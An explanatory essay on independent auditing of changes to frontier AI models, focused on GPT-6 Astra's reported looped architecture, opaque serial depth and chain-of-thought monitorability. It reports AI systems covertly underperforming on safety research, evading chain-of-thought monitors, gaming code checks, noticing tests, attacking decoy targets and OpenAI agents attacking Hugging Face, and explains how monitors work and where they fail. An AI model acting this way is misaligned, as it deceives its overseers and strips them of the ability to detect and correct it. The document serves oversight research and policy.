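# Independent auditing of architecture and other changes to frontier AI models

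## What a model change is, and what an independent audit adds

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as models that perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of tests. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and keep changing them before and after release. The changes range from altering how the model computes to editing one sentence in a file of instructions. The company that makes a change usually also tests it and decides what to tell the public about it.

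In an independent audit, an outside body examines evidence the public cannot see, compares it with the company's claims or a stated standard, and reports what it finds. Which checks would be useful depends on what a developer can change, and explaining that requires some background on how the models work.

### How a language model works

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that multiplies and adds them in a fixed order. Training determines the weights. The program predicts text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. Nobody can work out all of a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, which is why much safety work consists of testing.

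Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, chunks that range from one character to a whole word. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a long answer takes thousands of rounds. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, also reach the model as tokens, ahead of the user's first message. A developer can therefore change the model's behaviour by editing a sentence in the system prompt, without changing its weights.

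In each round, the tokens pass through a stack of layers. A layer is a block of arithmetic that takes a list of numbers for each token and passes an altered list to the next layer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, modern frontier models probably have around 100 layers. In an ordinary design, the model can therefore take only about 100 steps in a row before it must produce a token. Researchers call this limit the model's serial depth.

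Hard problems can need more steps than that. Since 2024 the usual solution has been a chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate results as text, reads them back and continues. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of working gets 100,000 layer-steps and produces a readable token after every 100. Astral Codex Ten points out that developers wanted this to make models more capable, and that the safety benefit, that people and monitoring programs can read the working, was a coincidence. But the text may leave out things that matter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of two models that cheat, one with a chain of thought that spells out the plan and one without. Only the first is easy to monitor. And when thousands of copies write millions of pages, other AI systems have to do the reading, and they make mistakes.

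### The parts a developer can change

A model's architecture is how its computation is arranged, including how many layers it has, whether any of them run more than once, what the model keeps in memory, and which results flow where. A developer might send the output of a block of layers back through the same block several times before the model writes its next token. Outsiders would probably not notice, because they can measure only response time and price, and a faster chip can change both as well. The public learned from press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra apparently loops its layers in this way. Kahn (2026) describes these reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. After using the model for a couple of days, Raschka (2026) still wrote of "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

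Pretraining is the first and broadest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Suppose a developer adds a large collection of virology papers to that text. Any user can find out roughly how recent the training text is by asking the model about the news, but can't learn which texts were added that way. A virologist with a good private set of questions might notice that the model had improved, but could only guess why.

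In later training, developers show the model chosen examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, where a program or a person scores the model's attempts and an algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. A typical example is rewarding code that passes automatic checks, which makes the model a better programmer but can also make it better at fooling the checks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out the company's view that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Users notice changes of style from one model to the next, but they will miss a tendency that shows up once in ten thousand tasks.

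The system prompt is the easiest part to change. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a 3% drop on one evaluation when the company later ran a broader set. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The outsiders who could notice a problem were the paying users, but they could not have identified the line that caused it.

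Tools and surrounding software determine what a model can reach. A model that could only describe how to delete a file can delete it once it is able to run commands on a computer, even though its weights haven't changed. Customers can see the tools in the product they use, but not what the company's internal copies of the model can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then rebuilt its research systems to cut models in training off from the live internet, and outsiders know this only because OpenAI described it.

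Safeguards are the filters, monitors and account limits around the model. A developer might lower the sensitivity of a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. Outsiders quickly notice when a filter becomes stricter, because legitimate researchers complain about refusals, but a looser filter draws no complaints and is most likely to be found by people looking for a gap in the safeguards.

### Architecture changes and the wider class

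An architecture change, in the strict sense, is a change to how a model computes, meaning its layers, loops, memory or the flow of information between them. A simple test is whether the program is different once the values of the weights and all the text are set aside. Running a block of layers four times instead of once counts as an architecture change, but adding training data does not. A longer chain of thought does not count either, since the model performs the same computation for more rounds.

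The strict category is worth naming separately because a new architecture can alter how much of a model's working appears as text. But it is a poor way to set the scope of an audit, partly because architecture rarely changes alone. A new arrangement of layers needs newly trained weights, and the developer will normally have new data and training methods by then, so comparing the old and new models shows the combined effect of all these changes.

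The larger reason is that a system's risk can change even when the model does not. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for cases where an audit's result goes out of date although the checkpoint has stayed the same. Their examples are ordinary changes, such as enabling a new tool, swapping one safety classifier for another, or sending some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day. Any of these can materially change how easily someone could misuse the system. They also warn against auditing only the most visible product, since a developer keeps many variants at once, including internal tools with broader permissions than anything on sale.

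The drop in Claude Code's quality in the spring is a good illustration, though the harm was poor code and not danger. The April prompt line was the last of three changes. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, so the model thought less before answering. On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights stayed the same throughout. The interface through which outside programmers reach the model directly was also unchanged, so an auditor who had tested either the weights or the interface would have found nothing wrong.

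The bug got through human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by staff, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Neither internal use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Users reported them because the tool had become worse at work they did every day. Users seem unlikely to report a change that made a model slightly more helpful to an attacker, or slightly less candid in its chain of thought, so an outside examiner has the most to add on changes like these.

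So the practical question covers all model changes, meaning any change to architecture, training, instructions, tools or safeguards that can alter what the system does. That includes far more changes than anyone could audit one by one.

### Unilateral control

Unilateral control here means that one company chooses the change, tests it, describes it and deploys it. Nobody outside the company has to agree to any of these steps or even know about them.

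OpenAI, which has added a good deal of process, published an account of its procedure in November 2026. A model moves through three stages: research, use by employees, and release to others. It needs an internal safety review to advance. Any further checks also come from within the organisation. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above the company, may oversee them.

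None of this implies that OpenAI was careless. It also reports that it has paused internal training and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. But OpenAI set those standards, gathered the evidence and made the decision itself, so an outsider cannot tell whether the decision was well founded or just lucky.

### Evaluation, disclosure, inspection and audit

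People use "audit" loosely for almost any outside look at an AI system. These activities differ in who sets the question, who sees the evidence, who judges, and who publishes.

| Activity | Who sets the question | Who sees the evidence | Who judges | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Whoever runs the test, most often the developer | The tester; outside testers mostly see only the model's answers | The tester | Usually the developer, sometimes the outside tester |
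| Disclosure | The developer, or a law that lists topics | The developer | The reader, from what the developer shows | The developer |
| Inspection by a regulator | The regulator, within its legal powers | The regulator, which can demand documents | The regulator, against the law | The regulator, if it chooses or must |
| Third-party audit | The auditor, from a stated standard or the developer's claims | The auditor, including non-public material | The auditor | The auditor, subject to agreed redactions |

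An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, typically by giving it a series of questions or staged situations and analysing the responses. Having outsiders run the test does not make it an audit, because the developer may still control the conditions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days with an unreleased OpenAI model and received four. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its work, so the developer's timetable helped determine what was tested.

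Disclosure is what the developer tells the public, mainly in the system card released with a new model. A law can require some of it, as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act does, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how the state implements that act to matter around the world. Even when the law requires disclosure, the description still comes from the developer. More disclosure would help, but Brundage and colleagues fairly point out that many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and many of the rest mean little to readers without expert training.

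Inspection rests on legal power, which lets a regulator demand documents that a company would rather withhold. Government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already test frontier models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. Where developers take part voluntarily, though, this testing is evaluation by a public body rather than inspection.

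Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a rigorous third party both verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both jobs require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as that the company ran a certain test and got a certain result. They wrote in January 2026 that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, although they counted a few early reviews at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Several of the co-authors work at organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the idea catching on. Their definition is still the most careful one available, and it excludes much of what their own organisations do.

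Real arrangements often fit more than one row of the table. In November 2026 Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, agreed to a four-month assessment at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine four specific claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions. It will reach its own conclusions and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The arrangement therefore resembles an audit on three of the four questions, but OpenAI's control over the fourth, who sees the evidence, could weaken the rest, because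 an assessor's judgement depends on the evidence it sees.

### Knowledge of a decision and power over it

When a company changes a model, people outside it might want to know that the change happened, what the company knew at the time, which tests it ran, what the tests showed and who approved it. They might also want something different, the power to stop the change, delay it, attach conditions to it or have it reversed.

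An auditor can be more confident about how a company reached its decision to release a changed model than about whether the decision was safe. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a moderately deep audit could conclude, for example, that the auditors reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. An auditor can establish this from records, interviews and repeated tests. Predicting what the changed model will do in the world is much harder. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

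An audit does not by definition give the auditor power to block a release, so a company can go ahead despite a damning report. Publicity may deter it, and the prospect of an outside review may prompt it to fix problems earlier, but the company still chooses its response. Outsiders gain power over the change only if someone has attached a consequence to the audit's findings, through a contract, an insurer's condition, a large customer's purchasing rule, or a law. Three US states have laid the groundwork for such laws, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Brundage and colleagues likewise present auditing as a complement to regulation and say that it needs meaningful standards with strong incentives to comply. They would have private bodies carry out the audits while governments accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones.

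There is a case for giving auditors knowledge of a model change without the power to block it. An auditor with a veto would be an unelected regulator, quite possibly paid by the company it regulates. But an auditor needs some power just to obtain the knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over their evaluators and can almost dictate terms. An auditor who works by invitation learns only what the company agrees to show, and the company can decline to invite the same auditor again.

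## The recurrent-depth design of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2025, fourteen months before Astra's release, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) asked developers to keep track of how readable their models' chains of thought were. About 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere signed the paper, and several of them later disagreed about Astra's design. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both then at Redwood Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo.

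Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why reading a chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour. A model may tend to write its reasoning down, though later training could remove this habit. On hard tasks, it also needs to write its reasoning down because its architecture limits its serial depth, so a new architecture can weaken this need. They list novel architectures among the threats to monitorability, alongside heavier reinforcement learning and training that rewards or punishes what the chain of thought contains.

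The paper recommended that developers publish monitorability results in system cards once credible tests existed, and weigh those results when deciding what to train and release. On architecture, it suggested only that developers "might consider whether to proceed" with a design that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and then document the decision in the system card if they deploy the model. A company that believed its new design was still monitorable could argue that this suggestion did not apply.

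### The press report and OpenAI's reply

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. It cited an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), recurrent depth is commercially attractive because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. The drawback is that the model has less need to write down its reasoning.

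Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, which relays The Information's reporting, reports that Shlegeris warned that scaling the technique up further could end monitoring altogether, and that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called for legislation to stop a race between companies. People at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly discussing similar approaches. Hashim describes Astra's step as very small but potentially significant, and adds that some researchers object to any such step because they want a norm against trading monitorability for performance.

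Pachocki replied publicly that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He gave one number, saying that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra loops its layers. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had himself signed the 2025 request to evaluate and report monitorability, which a code of practice in Europe turns into a filing to a regulator.

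OpenAI reported the result but not the design. On 3 September it wrote in Astra's system card that the model shows a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as putting Astra significantly below GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most output lengths. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced the company's method for measuring this. In one kind of test, a monitoring program has to work out from the chain of thought whether testers altered the model's instructions.

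Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, had by then moved to OpenAI. According to Gizmodo, he said that monitorability fell because the models had become more intelligent, not because of "architecture changes". OpenAI also promised in the card not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit", but it did not specify the limit, so nobody could later show that OpenAI had crossed it.

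### How a loop adds hidden steps

Astra's layer counts are not public, so take an invented model with 80 layers. Layers 1 to 20 run once. Layers 21 to 60 form the loop: the output of layer 60 goes back into layer 21, and the data pass through these 40 layers three times in all. Layers 61 to 80 then run once, and the model writes its token. The serial depth is

20 + (3 × 40) + 20 = 160 steps.

The developer stores the weights of 80 layers but gets as many consecutive steps as in a 160-layer model. Each token still needs about as much arithmetic as it would with 160 layers, so the design saves memory but not computing time.

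Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why a developer would not simply make a model loop a million times. First, each pass uses computing power, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between more processing per token and more tokens of written reasoning. Second, models learn to reason partly from text in which people write out their working, and developers cannot yet train a model to keep looping until it has solved a long problem.

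Safety researchers have a far greater fear of models that carry an unreadable state from token to token. In these models, the final list of numbers from one round becomes the input to the next. If the invented model worked this way for 1,000 rounds, it could take 160 × 1,000 = 160,000 steps without producing any readable text. The looped model also takes 160,000 steps to write 1,000 tokens, but it writes a token after every 160 steps, however long the answer gets. Researchers call reasoning in an unreadable internal form "neuralese", and much of the confusion in September came from using that word for both designs.

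Ordinary models also keep the numbers they computed for earlier tokens and use them in later rounds. This does not add depth, because a layer can use only what lower layers produced for the earlier tokens, so every path runs upwards through the stack and ends at the top. As Korbak and colleagues explain, information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the written text.

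In a looped model, that guarantee depends on which stored values each pass can read. If the first pass at a new token can read what the third pass stored at the previous token, information can go through the loop again with every token, and the hidden depth grows with the length of the answer. Someone who knows only that a model loops three times cannot tell whether this is happening.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

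Counting layers is a rough way to measure this, since one company's layer may contain much more computation than another's. Six months before the dispute, three Google DeepMind researchers proposed a stricter measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026). They break a model's computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers, such as a single addition. These operations connect to form a circuit, and the circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a computer can add both pairs at once and then add the two results. Adding n numbers has a depth of about log₂ n.

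Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so the definition uses the shallowest:

depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* ( max over paths *P* in *C* ( length of *P* ) )

The size of *C* may grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of weights, because otherwise a gigantic table of ready-made answers would count as a shallow circuit. The *opaque* serial depth is the greatest depth between the points that a person can read, normally the tokens.

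Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably intractable, but the depth of any working circuit is an upper limit on the minimum depth. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, that limit is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T* steps, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps, and the limit is 11,662 steps for the longest text the model supports.

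Other designs behave very differently. In the table below, *L* is the number of layers, *D* is the length of the list of numbers for each token, and *C* is the number of rounds of hidden reasoning. The formulas omit constant factors.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a state along the text within a layer | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
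| Chain of thought in unreadable numbers | *L* × *C* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Unreadable memory that lasts from one query to the next | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

A looped model of the harmless kind belongs in the top row, with each pass counted as additional layers, so *L* is 160 rather than 80 for the invented model. If Pachocki's figure covers the whole computation between readable tokens, it rules out the two bottom rows for any answer of useful length. But he did not say whether he was counting layers or elementary operations, and OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's depth. Astral Codex Ten's figures of 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra were guesses made for illustration.

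The hardest part of the definition is deciding what counts as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this takes judgement. Redwood Research proposed a rule on 10 September, nine days after the press report, and expanded it into a paper in November. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count an output as readable if it meets three conditions:

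- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The developer has not since added outputs without such a meaning, for example lists of numbers or invented tokens.
- The developer has not altered the model to treat the outputs as some other kind of data, such as a code for its own internal state.

The rule deliberately counts a chain of thought as readable even if reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a number that depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer intends to run the model. A company can then calculate it before training starts, when plans are easiest to change. They found that depth in open-weight models mostly follows the layer count and has grown slowly in recent years. They recommend reporting depth alongside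 direct tests of monitorability, and they warn that a low-depth model might learn bad behavior if the developer trains it on the outputs of a high-depth model.

### OpenAI's study of November 2026

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), published by OpenAI on 10 November, investigates why chains of thought become harder to monitor. It examines the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. According to Inc. Russia, the models studied ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers used two proxies for monitorability, which were a model's capability without a chain of thought and its control over its chain of thought.

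No-CoT capability is how well a model solves problems without writing a chain of thought. A model that can do a task this way need not leave any reasoning for a monitor to read. Researchers can express the capability as a time horizon, meaning the length of task the model completes without written reasoning, measured by how long a person would need. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) had already called for tests of this kind on dangerous abilities. It argued that a developer who relies on reading the chain of thought must also show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe in a single run through its layers.

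Chain-of-thought controllability is how often a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning may contain. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the example of answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. A high score is worrying because a model that can leave out a word on request might also leave out a plan. In March 2026, OpenAI found that current models struggled to follow such instructions even when told that someone was monitoring them. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time in chains of 10,000 characters.

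The system card for Astra gave very different results. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Scores fall as chains get longer, so the March figure is not directly comparable, but the choice of test cannot explain such a large rise across these three models.

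In the November study, Pachocki and colleagues found that one stand-in, no-CoT capability, rises with better pretraining and with "some architectural changes". They measured pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Reinforcement learning and model-written data can increase the other stand-in, control over the chain of thought. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as OpenAI builds more intelligent ones.

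This partly reverses the March result, which was that reinforcement learning cut controllability by more than a factor of ten during training. Both results may be correct for the models and training methods involved. But a relationship that can change direction within eight months is a poor basis for predicting the next model, so an auditor would have to measure it again for each new model.

The study also complicates Korbak's explanation from September, because it counts architecture among the causes of no-CoT capability. Korbak co-wrote the study but has since left OpenAI. His explanation could still hold if the loop contributed little to Astra's drop compared with better pretraining. The study's summary mentions architectural changes but doesn't name recurrent depth or break down the causes for Astra.

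*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post from December, gives further evidence that better pretraining reliably makes models more capable without chain-of-thought (CoT), and argues that architectural improvements can add to this capability. draganover asks other developers to publish the relationship between pretraining and no-CoT capability for their own models, as OpenAI has done. This would be useful because, if ordinary progress in pretraining already erodes monitorability, a company could lose it even while avoiding every unusual architecture.

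The paper calls both stand-ins imperfect. Being able to edit a chain of thought is not evidence of a wish to deceive, and Inc. Russia reports that in some tests the models with more control were no better at getting past a monitor. It also cites an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power. A company serving millions of requests therefore has a financial reason to prefer the model that writes less.

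### Whether a loop is worse than more layers

Astral Codex Ten makes the best argument against alarm over this design. A four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times has a depth of 1 + (3 × 2) + 1 = 8, the same as an ordinary eight-layer model. Developers have been adding layers for years, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and few people objected. Another company could release a model with 180 separate layers, and it would have as much room for hidden reasoning as a looped model of the same depth.

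A loop seems no more opaque than a stack of layers of equal depth. The better objections to Astra concern what a developer gains from the loop and how many times it can run.

Repeating a layer adds another step but, unlike adding a new layer, no extra room for knowledge. Astral Codex Ten asked Fable, an Anthropic model, to estimate the gains in model generations, where one generation is a jump like that from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Fable estimated about 0.25 for doubling the real layers and 0.03 for doubling them with a loop. An AI system's guess is weak evidence, and Fable's estimates varied widely with the type of task. But if the direction is right, looping adds less capability for each additional hidden step than adding layers does. A looped model would then be deeper than an ordinary model of equal ability, but probably less capable, and so less dangerous, than an ordinary model of equal depth.

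A loop also makes depth much easier to increase. Running ten passes instead of three would take the invented model from 160 steps to 440 without adding any stored layers. An ordinary model would need 360 more layers and the memory to hold them. Computing costs would still discourage the developer, but computing gets cheaper. If the developer had trained the model to cope with varying numbers of passes, someone could change the depth after release by editing a setting, and an audit of the stored weights alone could miss the change. This is one reason Sheffield and colleagues include the intended way of running the model in their measure.

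### Whether limited depth limits the risk

Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 consecutive steps to work out. A model with a depth of 100 must split the work into at least 10 stretches, writing a token between them, and a model with a depth of 200 needs at least five. Doubling the depth roughly halves the number of points at which a monitor might notice something, but some remain. A model that could take 160,000 steps in a row could work out the whole plan without writing anything.

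The depth limit guarantees only that a model writes ten tokens, which is less than a sentence. In practice models write far more than this minimum, but the limit does nothing to preserve that tendency.

Depth also doesn't measure how much a model does in each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their measure to allow any amount of parallel work, so a wider model can do more at the same depth. OpenAI's November study found that better pretraining also increases no-CoT capability. Because Astra builds on three more years of progress in pretraining, it could have the same depth as GPT-4 and still solve problems without CoT that GPT-4 could not solve that way.

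Some harms may require little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues left open in 2025 whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, and the tests of Astra suggest that this is a practical worry. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks, even at the highest reasoning settings, contained no chain-of-thought tokens, only commands to tools. Those commands count as readable text when opaque depth is measured, so the count restarts after each one. The attacks therefore would not register as unusually opaque, even though a monitor had no reasoning to read.

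Later incidents are consistent with this. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that in most sessions where Astra did poor work on safety research, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform.

OpenAI also reports some reassuring evidence. It says it has not seen Astra hide messages inside innocent-looking text, and takes this as a sign that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the evasion occurred when testers had told the model to evade. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and it produced about half as many of the more serious warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, if those warnings came from monitors that read the chain of thought, a model that is harder to monitor would produce fewer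 of them even if it behaved no better.

Training can also change a model's monitorability without a change in architecture. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's eventual answer. This improved monitorability in all three of their test models, whose chains of thought had become less monitorable after earlier training. Whether it works on a frontier model with a loop is an open question. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

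A sudden, large increase in depth would therefore be a good reason to halt a project and ask questions. A modest figure like Pachocki's rules out the most extreme designs but doesn't resolve most of the other concerns.

### What outsiders could check

In April 2026, before the dispute began, OpenAI released most of its monitorability test data and the code that calculates the score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Outsiders can run these tests on any model whose full chain of thought they can see. To repeat OpenAI's results for Astra, they would need Astra's unedited chains of thought.

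| Statement | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra loops its layers | One anonymous source; OpenAI did not deny it | Still unconfirmed; even in December draganover wrote "reportedly" |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | OpenAI's word, with no stated unit | OpenAI's word, though Redwood had published a precise definition |
| Ordinary models have gained depth slowly | Anyone could calculate it for open-weight models | Sheffield and colleagues had published the comparison |
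| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI published the result; outsiders had part of the test material | The same |
| Better pretraining raises no-CoT capability | Outsiders could test it on open-weight models | OpenAI had published evidence from its own models |
| The loop did not cause Astra's drop in monitorability | OpenAI's word | OpenAI's word, with architecture now among the acknowledged influences |

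The disputed statements, about Astra's design and its effects, still rest on OpenAI's word. The depth claim would be the easiest of them to settle. Google DeepMind's researchers have released a calculator that works out an upper limit on a model's depth in seconds, using the program that defines the model but not the trained weights. On Gemma 3 its results were about 28% higher than careful calculations by hand, which can take several hours. It handles only models written in one programming framework and needs a new formula for any unfamiliar operation, so an auditor would have some work to do. The auditor would also need access to the architecture of two models, one of them released in 2023.

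## What developers test and publish on their own

Most of what the public knows about the safety of GPT-6 Astra comes from its system card. Companies also publish risk assessments under their own safety policies, write safety cases and invite outsiders to run tests. Much of this is voluntary.

### System cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, on subjects from health advice to cyber attacks. In the section on data and training, OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets", filtered them, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. The section doesn't mention layers or loops. OpenAI mentions architecture later, when it discusses why Astra has more control over its chain of thought than earlier models. The company is "quite confident" that the difference is not "differentially due to any architectural changes".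 That wording leaves open whether the architecture changed, and the passage contains no experiment that a reader could check.

OpenAI published details of the architecture of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, including its exact vocabulary size (201,088 tokens) and how each layer weights earlier tokens. Keeping these details secret would have been pointless, because anyone who runs the model needs the code that defines it. But OpenAI has reason to protect Astra's design from competitors.

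Other companies' cards can be much longer. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi wrote in June that Anthropic's cards contain a lot that OpenAI's lack. His examples were fuller studies of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and of the model's own welfare, neither of which concerns design. Across the industry, business customers who can't see a model's training or architecture often have to judge it by its performance and documentation, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

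Comparisons between models can hide changes. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. The GPT-5.6 Sol in Astra's card may therefore differ from the Sol that customers first received, and readers can't tell what, if anything, OpenAI changed.

In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, the monitor raised 34 serious warnings for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks. This drop also needs to be read with caution, because the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, which has become less revealing. Astra also wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The gap in warnings persisted when OpenAI excluded the cases where either model wrote this, but a model can recognise a possible test without mentioning it.

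Astra probably behaves better than Sol. OpenAI planted a decoy target in some very hard hacking tasks, and Sol attacked it 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. Such an attack is visible without a chain of thought. But the halving of serious warnings is a poor estimate of how much Astra improved.

### Risk assessments and safety cases

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the procedure in most of these companies' safety policies. An internal team tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In a published risk report, the company explains which threshold the model reached and why it went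 ahead.

Developers can publish this information before release. In August 2026, weeks before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. But thresholds are a coarse way to track model changes. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, are both rated Critical, and thezvi points out that OpenAI has no higher level to test for, so the rating can't show any further increase. A rating also doesn't identify what raised the capability.

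A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Forum lists its parts as a specific claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it, and the conditions under which it holds. This format suits model changes because a developer can tie an assumption to a design. For example, if an argument relies on monitors reading the chain of thought and the developer then adds a loop, someone has to test again whether the model can do the dangerous part of the work without writing it in the chain of thought.

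In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases during frontier reinforcement learning, so that the safety argument would come before the decision. In November it wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders may still learn little, because OpenAI can announce that a safety case exists and reached a favourable conclusion without publishing the evidence and assumptions behind it. When the model later changes, the assumptions matter most, because they determine whether the old argument still applies.

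### Tests by invited outsiders

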